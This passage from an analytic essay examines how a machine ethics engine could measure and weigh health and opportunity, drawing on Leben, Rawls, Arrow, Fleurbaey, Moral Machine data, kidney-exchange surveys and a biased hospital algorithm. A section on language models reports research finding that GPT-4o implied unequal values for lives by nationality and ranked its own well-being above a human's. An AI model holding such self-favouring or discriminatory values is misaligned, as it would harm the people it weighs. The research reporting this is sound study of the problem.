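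Leben admits in a note that the ratio can't separate opportunities lost to blindness itself from those lost to discrimination against blind people. Experiments can isolate some of the discrimination. For *The Disability Employment Puzzle* (2018), Ameri, Schur, Adya and colleagues sent about 6,000 fictional applications for accounting jobs. Applications that mentioned a spinal cord injury or Asperger's syndrome, which were unlikely to affect the work, drew 26 per cent fewer expressions of interest from employers than those that mentioned no disability.

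This limitation matters less for an ethics engine than for a government. If a robot blinds someone, she will have to live with both the blindness and the prejudice against blind people, so both count toward her loss. A government has more reason to separate the two, because it has to choose between paying for eye surgery and enforcing employment law.

A bigger problem for the engine is that blind people differ from sighted people in ways that blindness didn't cause. Most are over 50, so their low rate of employment partly reflects retirement. Poverty makes blindness more likely and a degree less likely, so some blind people without degrees wouldn't have earned one even if they could see. Comparing people of the same age and background would remove part of this error. Without such corrections, the ratio reflects how blind people live rather than how blinding this particular person would affect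 her, which is what the engine has to estimate.

The engine also deals with events, whereas the ratio applies to lasting conditions. There is no group of people whom robots have dragged onto the right train, so there is no participation rate to compare with Bill's. A designer can't simply scale the figures by time either. If blindness removes 90 per cent of a person's opportunities, a week with bandaged eyes doesn't remove a fifty-second of that over the year, because she will still get her degree and keep her job.

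### Plans, effort and access

In *Just Health Care* (1985), the philosopher Norman Daniels defined the normal opportunity range as the array of life plans that reasonable people in a given society are likely to make for themselves. A person's fair share is the part of this range that would be open to her, with her talents, if she were healthy, and an illness is more serious the more of that share it closes off. The range depends on the society, so dyslexia matters less where few people read. A person's share is the same whichever plan she has chosen, so a damaged hand counts the same for a concert pianist as for an equally gifted woman who never took lessons.

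This measure removes some of the errors in Leben's ratio, since it compares a person with her own healthy self instead of with the population. It also applies to one person under one action. If a nurse could follow 40 plans and a robot's mistake injures her back and rules out 10, she loses a quarter of her range. But it is unclear how to count the plans, since nursing in a school and nursing in a hospital could be one plan or two. Daniels offered no such count, and described the range as a fairly crude guide to which health needs matter most across a society.

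Counting options is also a poor measure of what they are worth. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, considered three conditions that look harmless:

- A person with only one option has no freedom of choice, whatever the option is.
- Two options give more freedom than one.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which set gives more freedom.

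"On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice" (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) proves that only one ranking satisfies its three axioms, and that ranking counts the options. By this measure, a choice between a red car and a blue car offers as much freedom as a choice between a car and a train. To distinguish the two, a designer has to say how different the options are or how much each one matters, which reintroduces the value judgements that counting was supposed to avoid. A nurse, for example, might hardly care about losing access to ten kinds of office work but be devastated to lose the ability to have children.

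The economist John Roemer addressed the problem of preference directly in *Equality of Opportunity* (1998). He divided the causes of an outcome into effort and circumstances, for which it would be wrong to hold people responsible. People with the same circumstances form a type. Because circumstances also affect how hard people try, he compared effort by rank within each type. For example, if the typical 60-year-old steelworker has smoked for 30 years and the typical professor of that age for 8, Roemer would hold a steelworker and a professor with those histories equally responsible for their smoking.

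His rule then looks at each rank of effort, finds the type that does worst there, and averages those worst results over all the ranks. Here are two policies and the incomes they produce, in thousands, for people with low, middling and high effort:

| | Educated parents | Uneducated parents | Worst at each rank | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 20, 40, 60 | 10, 20, 30 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
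| Policy 2 | 18, 36, 54 | 14, 24, 34 | 14, 24, 34 | 24 |

Roemer's rule picks the second policy. It uses maximin between types, as Leben would, and an average over degrees of effort, as Harsanyi would.

The table lists the income of a person of a given type and rank under each policy. Equality of opportunity, however, is a relation between the columns, so no one person has an amount of it. To use the method, a robot would have to know how hard someone has tried compared with others of her type, and how its action would change the results for that whole type. Any circumstance that the researchers don't record also gets counted as effort. Without data on eyesight, for example, they would attribute a blind man's low income to low effort.

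Economists at the World Bank and several universities and institutes avoided judging effort by studying children. Paes de Barros, Ferreira and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Inequality of Opportunities in Latin America and the Caribbean*, introduced the Human Opportunity Index, which measures access to basic services such as clean water, electricity and schooling. A child isn't responsible for whether her home has clean water, so any difference linked to her sex, her parents' education or where she lives counts as unequal opportunity. The index is:

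HOI = C × (1 − D)

C is the share of all children who have the service. D is the share of available places that would have to move from better-served to worse-served groups for every group to have the same rate.

A region has 100 children, half rural and half urban, and 60 school places. If 30 rural and 30 urban children attend, D is 0 and the index is 0.6. If 20 rural and 40 urban children attend, 10 of the 60 places would have to move to rural children to equalize attendance, so D is one sixth and the index is 0.6 × 5/6, or 0.5. From there, five new places for urban children would raise the index to 0.525, and five for rural children would raise it to 0.575. With two groups of equal size, a place for the worse-served group counts three times as much as a place for the other. Maximin would give the urban places no weight as long as urban children were ahead.

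An opportunity index of 0.5 describes a population, but the economists calculate it by first estimating each child's chance of access from her circumstances, and a machine could use that chance directly. If moving a family to another district raised a girl's estimated chance of finishing primary school from 0.4 to 0.7, the gain would be 0.3. This number has a clear meaning and applies to one person under one action. It is also a prediction from group data, so two girls with the same recorded circumstances get the same figure even if one has a teacher for a mother and the other has a sick brother to look after. The 0.3 would be right only if the district itself made the difference. If ambitious parents tend to choose that district, the move might raise her chance by much less.

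### Asking people what they can do

Health economists measure opportunity more directly, by asking people what they are able to have and do. They use the ICECAP questionnaires, which researchers in Britain developed from Sen's idea of capabilities. The version for older people, ICECAP-O, has five questions, covering love and friendship, thinking about the future without concern, doing things that make a person feel valued, enjoyment, and independence. Each question has four possible answers. For independence, these are being able to be independent in everything, many things, a few things or nothing. There are therefore 4⁵, or 1,024, possible sets of answers.

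In *Valuing the ICECAP Capability Index for Older People*, Coast, Flynn and colleagues (2008) scored the answers by showing older people descriptions made up of one answer to each of the five questions and asking them to pick the best and worst thing in each description. Answers got higher values if people often chose them as best and lower values if people often chose them as worst. The researchers then set the scale so that the lowest answers to the five questions add up to 0 and the highest add up to 1.

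A man with mild memory loss who gives the second-highest answer to every question scores 0.868. If a care robot started locking his front door at night, he would stop worrying about the future, which adds 0.072. But he would be independent in only a few things, which subtracts 0.077, and could do only a few things that make him feel valued, which subtracts 0.050. His score would fall to 0.813, so the robot should leave the door unlocked unless wandering at night puts him in danger.

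The ICECAP values also show how gains and losses differ in size. Moving from no independence to independence in a few things adds 0.159, while moving from independence in many things to complete independence adds only 0.025. An engine needs this kind of information to compare a gain near the bottom of the scale with one near the top.

One drawback is that the questionnaire measures more than Leben's kind of opportunity. It includes love and enjoyment, which aren't on his list, and the version for all adults asks about achievement and progress, so it might record a loss if Bill missed the career-changing meeting that Leben calls a secondary good. Because the values are averages, they treat independence as equally important to the man with memory loss and to a neighbour who likes having people do things for her. People who have got used to a restriction may report that they can do all they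 want, as Sen's cheerful man might. The robot would also have to predict the answers before it acted. Trials that use ICECAP before and after a care service could help it predict the effects of lasting changes such as the locked door, but the four answers are too coarse to register a blocked corridor or a missed bus.

For small events of that kind, a narrower idea of opportunity may be enough. In *Distributive Justice as an Ethical Principle for Autonomous Vehicle Behavior*, Dietrich and Weisswange (2019), of a Honda research institute, argue that every manoeuvre a car makes changes the "operational possibilities" of the people around it, meaning how far they can meet their needs for safety, comfort and progress towards a destination. They adapt Rawls's principle of favouring the worst-off and treat road users equally, with possible exceptions such as ambulances. They tried the idea in a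 partly autonomous highway car and compared it with a version that based its decisions only on the car's own interests.

A car about to change lanes can estimate how hard the driver behind will have to brake and how much time she will lose. These estimates give a value for one person under one action, because the choice affects a few aims that nearly all drivers share for the next few seconds. A station robot could similarly work out which cities Bill can still reach and how late he would be. But this scheme has no common unit for an hour's delay and the loss of a person's sight. Dietrich and Weisswange confine the scheme to situations without serious danger and would have the car minimise deaths in the rest.

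### Leben's later account of fairness

Leben returned to opportunity in *AI Fairness: Designing Equal Opportunity Algorithms* (2025). The cases now come from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where programs judge large numbers of people. Miller's article from Leben's university, *In AI Fairness, Derek Leben Proposes a Theory of Algorithmic Justice*, describes the theory as still Rawlsian and based on principles that include autonomy, equal treatment and equal impact. Under the theory, a program should reach a minimum level of accuracy, ignore irrelevant attributes and provide equal opportunity.

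Designers can test much of this with existing statistics, which is a considerable advantage over counting units of opportunity, but the statistics conflict. According to Penguin Random House's description of *AI Fairness*, no model can satisfy all the usual measures of fairness at once in most realistic conditions, so companies have to choose. For example, if 60 people in one group of 100 applicants and 30 in another group of 100 would repay a loan, a program that made no mistakes would approve exactly those people. It would meet Hardt's condition but approve the first group twice as often. To approve 45 from each group, it would have to reject at least 15 people in the first who would repay and accept at least 15 in the second who would default.

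The conflict also bears on Leben's earlier measure of opportunity. In *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (2023), Leben cites a median wealth of about $24,000 for Black families in the United States and $188,000 for White families in 2019, and attributes such gaps mainly to historical injustice. He argues that a lender who forced approval rates to be equal would treat individuals unfairly. On this view, a low representation ratio among borrowers can be good evidence that people's opportunities have suffered even when it is poor evidence that this lender's decision restricted them. An ethics engine has to distinguish the two because it scores the effects of its own actions.

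The emphasis on irrelevant attributes is also poorly suited to a machine decision procedure. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* treats disability as a matter of luck that a fair hiring program would leave out of explicit consideration, though it also regards fairness as only one part of justice. A maintenance robot designed to protect people's opportunities would have to consider disability explicitly, because it needs information about who uses a wheelchair before it switches off the lift.

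The 2023 article contains something close to a measure of opportunity for one person. Leben thinks that people may fairly receive different treatment only because of things they could control, a view he draws partly from Roemer. A rejected borrower therefore has better evidence of a fair decision if a change within her power would have led to approval. He ranks three such changes from easiest to hardest: paying off $2,000 of debt, paying off $5,000, and paying off $5,000 and changing careers. The harder the change she would have needed to make, the less opportunity she had. An engine could similarly rank the effects of its actions by how much a person would have to give up to reach the aims that were open to her before.

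Ranking changes by difficulty would suit Bill, who might only have to catch a later train, and it doesn't depend on what blind people or Norwegians usually do. But Leben defines difficulty by how much a change conflicts with the person's other goals, so each ranking applies to only one borrower. Paying off $5,000 may be a nuisance for one applicant, while another would have to give up her flat to find $2,000.

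## Combining health, opportunity and resources in one number

Even if a machine has accurate figures for each person's health and opportunity, it may be unable to identify who is worst off, because one patient may have worse health but wider opportunities than another. Rawls faced the same problem with income and authority. To identify the worst-off group, he needed an index of primary goods, which combines a person's holdings into a single number using a weight for each good.

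The weights can determine who counts as worst off. Suppose one group of workers has an income of 20 and an authority score of 5, and another has 15 and 8. If the two goods count equally, the totals are 25 and 23, so the second group is worse off. If each unit of authority counts double, the totals are 30 and 31, so the first group is worse off.

### Rawls's partial answer

Rawls narrowed the problem in two ways. He ranked the basic liberties first and fair equality of opportunity second, and held that a just society gives both to everyone equally, so nobody has to weigh them against money. The index then covers only authority, income and wealth. Society also needs exact weights only for the least advantaged group, provided it is clear which group that is. Rawls thought it often would be, because better-off groups tend to have more of every good that varies. To set these weights, he proposed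 asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer, and he admitted that this relies on intuitive estimates.

Robert Paul Wolff (2013), in *The Indexing Problem Part One*, calls this treatment arbitrary and complains that Rawls gives very little ground for stipulating the priority of liberty. Kenneth Arrow (1973), in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*, points out that Rawls's argument assumes that, past a certain level of wealth, nobody would accept any amount of money for even a small loss of liberty. Arrow regards this as a claim about what people are like, which readers can judge for themselves. He adds that if it were true, a utilitarian who counted what people want would also put liberty first.

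A strict ranking avoids weights, but a robot could hardly use one. If freedom of movement always came before health, a care robot couldn't hold a patient's sleeve for a second to stop her falling downstairs, and if health always came first, it could lock her in her room to keep her from catching a cold. Rawls had in mind liberties such as freedom of conscience and the right to vote, for which a ranking is much more plausible. Leben thinks a robot should be able to make trades in both directions, restricting someone's mobility to save her life or injuring her slightly to free her from a kidnapper.

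### Arrow's objection

Arrow thought that using primary goods only moved the problem of comparing how well off people are. With a single good such as income, the comparison is easy. Rawls counts two people with the same income as equally well off, even if one is content with water and soy flour and the other is desperate without fine claret and plovers' eggs.

Arrow's next example is a haemophiliac who needs about $4,000 of treatment a year to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Like Sen's disabled man, he is worse off than a neighbour with the same income, but an index of income doesn't show the difference. Rawls could add health to the index, but he would then need a rate of exchange between health and wealth, which people disagree about just as they disagree about claret. Arrow concluded that weighing several goods is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal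 comparability" that Rawls started with. He also pointed out that if Rawls could reduce everything to one good, utilitarians could add up that same good, although they would need a common unit for it.

This objection is a bigger problem for Leben than for Rawls, because Leben's list of primary goods already includes health. Leben turned to primary goods partly to avoid comparing one person's enjoyment of opera with another's enjoyment of video games. A robot choosing between one person's health and another's mobility has to make the same kind of comparison.

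### Using only the order within each good

A cautious designer might trust only how people rank on each good. The designer might be confident that one person is healthier than another, and that the other has more opportunity, but not trust the size of either gap. Economists, including Charles Plott in *Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1978), soon developed Arrow's worry into impossibility results. A short argument with two goods shows why the cautious approach fails.

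Whenever one person has more health and the other has more opportunity, the index has only that pattern to go on. It must therefore give the same answer every time the pattern occurs. There are three possible answers:

- Health always wins, so a trivial gain in health outweighs the loss of nearly all opportunity.
- Opportunity always wins, with the opposite result.
- The two people always count as equally well off.

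The third answer leads to a contradiction. Take three people whose health and opportunity are (3, 2), (2, 1) and (1, 3). The first and third are equally well off by this rule, since one has more health and the other more opportunity. The second and third are equally well off for the same reason. So the first and second must be equally well off too, but the first has more of both goods.

An index that uses only these orders therefore has to let one good override the other completely. Arrow's theorem about combining voters' rankings extends this result to three or more goods, with each good treated as a voter and the overriding good as the dictator. To avoid this, a designer has to give meaning to amounts of each good and then choose a weight that relates a unit of one to a unit of another.

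### Fixed weights and people's own preferences

In 1990, the philosopher Richard Arneson described the choice of weights as a dilemma. Using the same weights for everybody imposes one view of the good life on people who don't share it. But an index that uses each person's own weights seems to measure how well her preferences are satisfied, and primary goods were supposed to replace that measure.

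The two halves of the dilemma can conflict even when one person has more of every good than another. The judgement that the first person is better off holds whatever the weights are, and Amartya Sen hoped that such judgements would settle many comparisons without an agreed index. *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006) proves that they conflict with respecting people's own preferences as soon as two people rank combinations of goods differently.

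Suppose Ana cares three times as much about a unit of health as about a unit of opportunity, and Ben cares three times as much about a unit of opportunity as about a unit of health. With health listed first, Ana's weights are (3, 1) and Ben's are (1, 3).

1. Ana with (3, 7) is better off than Ben with (2, 6), because she has more of both.
2. Ben is better off with (2, 6) than with (8, 2), because he prefers it, by 20 to 14 on his own weights.
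3. Ben with (8, 2) is better off than Ana with (7, 1), because he has more of both.
4. Ana is better off with (7, 1) than with (3, 7), because she prefers it, by 22 to 16 on hers.

The four judgements form a cycle which implies that Ana at (3, 7) is better off than herself, so no index can satisfy all of them. Replacing goods with sets of options doesn't help, since Fleurbaey derives the same conflict for opportunity sets.

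Allan Gibbard responded in *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1979) by doing without an index. His version of Rawls's principle uses a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked. This version fits much of what Rawls wrote, but a machine that had to choose between unranked prospects would need another rule.

Fleurbaey keeps the index and asks what information it may use. He considers three conditions:

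- If a person prefers one combination of goods to another, she is better off with it.
- Only the order of each person's preferences matters, not any figure for her satisfaction.
- The only fact about her utility that matters is its level at what she actually has, not at other combinations she might have had.

No index satisfies all three conditions. If we drop the first, we can use fixed weights, but these may override what people want. If we drop the second, we can compare people's satisfaction directly, but the problem in the opera and video games example returns.

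Fleurbaey prefers to drop the third. His example of an index that does so starts from a reference combination, say 10 units of each good. Each person's index is the fraction of that combination she would find exactly as good as what she has. The reference is worth 40 to Ana on her weights (3 × 10 + 10) and 40 to Ben on his. Ana's (3, 7) is worth 16 to her, so her index is 16/40, or 0.4. Ben's (2, 6) is worth 20 to him, so his index is 0.5. Ben comes out ahead although Ana has more of both goods, so the index breaks the circle by rejecting the first judgement. This is less strange than it sounds, because most of what Ana has is the good she values less, while Ben has mostly the good he values more.

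However, the choice of reference combination can change who counts as better off. At (7, 1), Ana's index is 22/40, or 0.55, which puts her above Ben at (2, 6). If the reference is 10 units of health and 5 of opportunity, her index becomes 22/35, or 0.63, his becomes 20/25, or 0.8, and Ben is better off. Fleurbaey would choose the reference on grounds of fairness. An equal share of the available goods is one candidate, if everyone has a right to such a share. This is in the spirit of Rawls, who wrote in 1982 that constructing the index is "a moral and practical problem", not a matter of measuring some psychological attribute. The index is a good answer to Arneson because it respects preferences without measuring satisfaction. But a machine could use it only with data on how each person would trade one good for another.

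### Leben's minimum across goods

Leben agrees that no common weight is available. He says an engine could add the goods up as a weighted sum if a coefficient described how much a person values one good over another, but "no such coefficient exists". A person can accept random police searches in exchange for fewer terrorist attacks, or think a society with such searches isn't worth living in, without being irrational. Nobody in the original position knows her own preferences about such trades, because they depend on personality.

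His solution is to apply maximin a second time, because people behind the veil know neither who they will be nor which goods they will care about most. If the machine has no data on whether someone values life over opportunity, it should pick the action with the highest minimum in either category.

Suppose one action gives a person 0.6 for health and 0.5 for opportunity, and another gives her 0.9 and 0.4. The lower figure is 0.5 for the first action and 0.4 for the second, so Leben's rule picks the first. If the designer then measures opportunity in units half the size, the opportunity figures double, though nothing in the person's life changes. The lower figures are now 0.6 and 0.8, so the rule picks the second action.

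| | Action 1 (health, opportunity) | Action 2 (health, opportunity) | Lowest figures | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scale | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.4 | 0.5 and 0.4 | Action 1 |
| Opportunity doubled | 0.6, 1.0 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.8 | Action 2 |

The engine's choice changes when the designer multiplies the opportunity figures by more than 1.5. To find the lowest figure, the engine has to treat some amount of health as equal to some amount of opportunity, and the scales determine those amounts. The scales therefore weight the goods against each other, though Leben never states this weighting. His default that all primary goods count equally has no definite meaning until someone fixes the units.

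He could reply that both scales have natural ends, with 0 for none of the good and 1 for a normal amount. On those scales, however, a robot would expose someone to an 80 per cent risk of death rather than certainly blind her, a choice few blind people would endorse. Blindness takes away 0.9 of a person's opportunity on the corrected figure from his example, and he measures loss of health by the risk of death, so the lowest changes would be −0.9 for blinding her and −0.8 for the risk of death.

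The caution in the rule is also excessive. Let w be the share of the weight that a person gives to health, so that the value of an action to her is:

w × health + (1 − w) × opportunity

If w could be anything from 0 to 1, the lowest possible value of an action is the lower of its two figures. Leben's rule is therefore right for an extremely cautious chooser who thinks she might care about only one of the goods. But Leben also says that everyone values all the primary goods, which rules out a w of 0 or 1. On the original scale, the first action is worth 0.5 + 0.1w and the second is worth 0.4 + 0.5w, so anyone whose w is above 0.25 does better with the second. If everyone's w were between 0.3 and 0.7, they would all prefer the second action, but Leben's rule would still pick the first. A designer with even rough evidence of how people trade health against opportunity could do better.

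### Counting the same loss twice

Any weighted sum also assumes that the goods are separate, but Leben's overlap. He lists essential resources both as a primary good and as a condition for opportunity, and he puts movement and perception under opportunity although losing either is usually an injury. If a robot destroys a man's wheelchair, the man loses a resource and, as a result, his mobility.

The overlap is greatest for health. On Norman Daniels's account, disease matters because it closes off plans a person could otherwise have followed. If that is the whole reason, a separate entry for health counts the same loss twice. For example, a procedure might score a woman's spinal injury at −0.3 for health and −0.4 for opportunity. It might score the loss to a resident whom a faulty door shuts out of work and social life at 0 for health and −0.5 for opportunity. Adding the scores makes the woman's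 loss larger, −0.7 against −0.5. But if the −0.3 only reflects her inability to walk, her opportunity score already counts that, and the resident has lost more, −0.5 against −0.4.

Leben's minimum happens to avoid this error. It compares only −0.4 with −0.5, so a second entry for the same loss changes nothing unless there is a tie. But it also ignores losses that are separate. If the spinal injury causes constant pain, the −0.3 measures a loss that the opportunity score doesn't include, and the rule still leaves it out.

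A better remedy would be to define the goods so that each loss counts under only one of them. Health could cover survival and pain, and opportunity could cover what a person is able to do. A designer would then have to split up the health scores that economists use. In Dolan's formula, the deductions for mobility and usual activities would move to opportunity and the deduction for pain would stay under health, but the deduction for having any problem at all doesn't clearly belong to either.

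### Correcting the weights by consent

Leben treats the engine's equal weights as defaults that each person can correct. Without this step, the robot shop assistant in his cigarette example would have no reason to give way. He also says that nearly everyone accepts the risk of flying for the sake of mobility. About 210 of the three billion people who flew commercially in one year died, or seven in every 100 million. If the risk were 1 per cent, Leben probably wouldn't fly, but he says he wouldn't morally criticise someone who did.

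Before the machine counts a stated preference, it has to confirm it by spoken, written or implied agreement. It then has to check that nobody is forcing the person, that she isn't a child, drunk or otherwise impaired, and that she knows enough about the subject. The checks become stricter as the possible loss grows. A robot clerk might ask one true-or-false question about smoking and lung disease, while a robot tattooist might require a waiting period and an online course before tattooing a spider across a customer's face.

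This is a sensible way to treat a customer who is choosing for herself, but it gives the engine less information than Leben suggests. He writes the smoker's corrected ranking as cigarette smoking above long-term health, but her purchase shows only that she prefers one packet to avoiding a very small risk. If the engine recorded the broader ranking, it might later protect her cigarettes even if she lost a lung as a result. To estimate the weight she gives to health, it would have to ask how much risk she would accept for a given amount of smoking, and similar questions about other goods.

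Relying on consent is also risky when one person's loss is weighed against another's, because it favours people who complain over people like Sen's cheerful man. A designer could let each person adjust how her own goods trade off against each other while keeping her maximum total loss fixed. That maximum would need a justification other than consent.

Leben accepts that a driverless car will almost never be able to consult anyone before a collision. He compares this to emergency medicine, where doctors may save a patient who might have refused treatment if asked. For a single patient that is a reasonable default, partly because she can refuse further treatment when she wakes up. But the default doesn't help when the car must choose between one stranger's sight and another's risk of death. A passenger could register her preferences when she bought the car, but pedestrians couldn't, so the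 car would use corrected weights for its owner and default weights for everyone else.

### Weights from the Moral Machine

A machine that can't consult the people in front of it could use the choices other people have made in similar cases. The best-known source of such choices is the Moral Machine, an online survey that Edmond Awad and colleagues described in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). Visitors saw pictures of a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should spare. The groups differed in nine ways, including size, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. The site collected nearly 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

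The researchers estimated how much each feature changed a group's chance of being spared. The strongest preferences were for humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The chance of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones, or roughly 75 per cent against 25 when one had to die. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan and China.

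In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the data to estimate a set of weights for each of about 1.3 million respondents, then averaged these to build a procedure that could decide new cases. But an average can misrepresent everybody. If half the population gives health a weight of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, a machine that uses 0.5 may pick a compromise that nobody ranks first.

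The survey also forced people to discriminate. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray, in *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), added the option of a car that treats people equally, most respondents chose it. The 0.49 may therefore show which way people lean when they have to choose, rather than a belief that cars should consider age. Visitors to the site weren't a representative sample, and every picture was about who would die, so the answers don't show how much mobility is worth a given risk of death, which is the weight Leben's engine lacks. Even a perfect survey on that question wouldn't establish whether the majority was right.

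### Weights for kidney patients

A study of kidney exchange came closer to a working system. Some patients have a friend or relative who is willing to give them a kidney but isn't a match. In an exchange, each donor gives to another donor's patient, and a program looks for the set of swaps that produces the most transplants. Several sets often tie for the most, so the program needs a way to choose among them.

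Rachel Freedman and colleagues, in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), used public preferences to break these ties. After an initial survey about which features should matter, they asked 289 people online to compare eight imaginary patients. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and were either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Respondents chose the young, healthy light drinker in 94 per cent of the comparisons that included that patient, and the old heavy drinker in remission in 6 per cent of the comparisons that included that one.

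The researchers converted the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that:

chance of choosing patient A over patient B = score of A / (score of A + score of B)

The top-ranked patient scored 1, a young, healthy heavy drinker 0.103, an old, healthy light drinker 0.070, and the bottom-ranked patient 0.0028. In simulated exchanges, high-scoring patients were more likely to get a kidney than before, and low-scoring patients were less likely. The number of transplants stayed the same because the program used the scores only to break ties. This restriction is a considerable strength of the design, since errors in the scores could not reduce the number of transplants.

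The scores measure how widely respondents agree on who should come first, not how much weight they give each patient. By the formula, a ratio of about ten to one between the top patient and the young heavy drinker means that about 91 per cent of choices between them favour the top patient. Each of those respondents might think she has only a slightly better claim. The answers also don't determine a scale for adding the scores. For example, one pair of transplants might go to patients who score 1 and 0.0028, and another pair to patients who score 0.236 and 0.103. The totals are 1.003 and 0.339, so the program chooses the first pair. The model fits the answers equally well if it uses the logarithms of the scores and compares differences instead of ratios. The totals are then about −5.9 and −3.7, so the program would choose the second pair.

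It is also unclear what respondents were weighing. Someone who ranked heavy drinkers low may have thought that the drinkers had damaged their own health, or that a new kidney wouldn't last in them. If the reason was that the kidney wouldn't last, an engine that also included medical forecasts would count the kidney's expected survival twice.

Later work dealt with disagreement between respondents and with changes of mind. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) used the same survey data to estimate a range of preferences, then drew a set of weights at random from that range each time the program matched patients. This gives minority views some influence, but it can treat identical patients differently on different days. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) trained programs to predict individual and group choices about kidneys,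 and examined how stable the choices were over time. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues asked the same people the same kidney questions in ten sessions over two weeks. Respondents changed their answers on controversial cases about 10 to 18 per cent of the time, so a survey on a single day can't fully capture even one person's weights in such cases.

### Exchange rates in language models

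Large language models can also answer thousands of such questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, presenting each pair in both orders in case a model tended to pick the first option. They then fitted a utility to every outcome. As in the kidney study, consistent choices produced large gaps between utilities. The choices of more capable models fitted a single set of utilities better, and the researchers concluded that these models have coherent value systems of their own.

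To find exchange rates, they varied the quantity of each good and fitted a curve:

utility of N units = a × ln(N) + b

The slope a shows how strongly the model responds to quantity, and b is the utility of a single unit. Two quantities of different goods are an even trade if their utilities are equal. By this method, OpenAI's model GPT-4o would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. In a comparison using quality-adjusted life years, it put its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The researchers presented these rates as a fault to correct, not as weights to use.

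The ten-to-one figure depends heavily on the slope. If two goods have the same slope a, the exchange rate between them is e raised to (the difference in b)/a. With a difference of 2.3 and a slope of 1, the rate is about 10. If the model's utilities are half as sensitive to quantity, so that the slope is 0.5, the rate is about 100. An extreme rate can therefore mean that a model's preferences depend strongly on nationality, or that they barely change when a question mentions a hundred lives instead of ten.

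In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that small changes in format considerably altered models' answers to questions about values. They also revisited the comparison of lives and found that GPT-4o mostly treated the lives as equal when allowed to. This closely matches what Bigman and Gray found with people and suggests that much of the apparent ranking came from forbidding a tie.

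In *LLM Exchange Rates Updated* (October 2025), the pseudonymous blogger Arctotherium repeated the forced comparisons on newer models. Most models' choices still implied unequal values for lives of different races and nationalities, though those of xAI's Grok 4 Fast were close to equal. Unequal rates were therefore not unique to GPT-4o, but they varied enough between models that a designer who took her weights from one model would be choosing those weights by choosing its supplier.

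Mazeika and colleagues proposed retraining a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which they simulated with a language model. In their test, this reduced the model's political bias. Real citizens with time to discuss the questions would be a more credible source of weights, and a designer could defend those weights as the outcome of a fair procedure. But she would be relying on the citizens' authority to decide, because she could not tell from their answers whether they had valued a lost hand correctly.

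## When a measurable proxy can guide a moral choice

Whoever supplies the weights, a machine still needs something to apply them to, and no sensor detects health or opportunity. A designer has to use a proxy, a measurable quantity that takes the place of the thing that matters. Leben uses the chance of survival for health and underrepresentation for opportunity. Every proxy is sometimes wrong, so a designer needs to know whether the errors would change what the machine does. Four tests help:

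1. The proxy ranks the available actions in the same order as the real good would.
2. Its errors don't fall mainly on one group of people.
3. It stays accurate once decisions depend on it.
4. The people affected can see their own figures and get mistakes corrected.

A proxy can rank the actions under consideration correctly even if it is badly wrong about the size of every benefit, or about actions that nobody is considering. But if an engine compares one person's loss with another's, the proxy must also rank losses correctly across people. The tests assume that the number is an estimate of what is better, not a definition of it.

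### Spending in place of illness

Many American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so the hospitals use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used program at one large academic hospital. The program, which did not use race as an input, gave each patient a risk score based on a year of insurance claims. The hospital automatically selected patients in the top 3 per cent for the extra help and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45 per cent.

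The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients with their later medical records. At the score that led to automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

The gap arose because the program predicted each patient's costs for the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less, probably because they had more difficulty getting care and less reason to trust doctors. The program therefore underestimated how sick Black patients were relative to White patients, even though it predicted their costs accurately.

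In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatic places rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. This overstates what better software could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a program can't know in advance. For a more realistic comparison, they trained three new programs on the same data, each to predict something different:

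| What the program predicts | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic illnesses in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high under one program as under another. A designer who checked only overall accuracy could have missed this, because each program was reasonably good at finding both expensive patients and sick ones. Doctors didn't make up the difference. Black patients were 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, and would have been 18.3 per cent if the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with the same scores.

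The company that made the program repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients with the same scores. When the company and the researchers changed the target to a mixture of predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell 84 per cent, to 7,758. They planned to put improvements of this kind into a future version, so the reduction is a test result from the company's records, not a measured change in who gets care.

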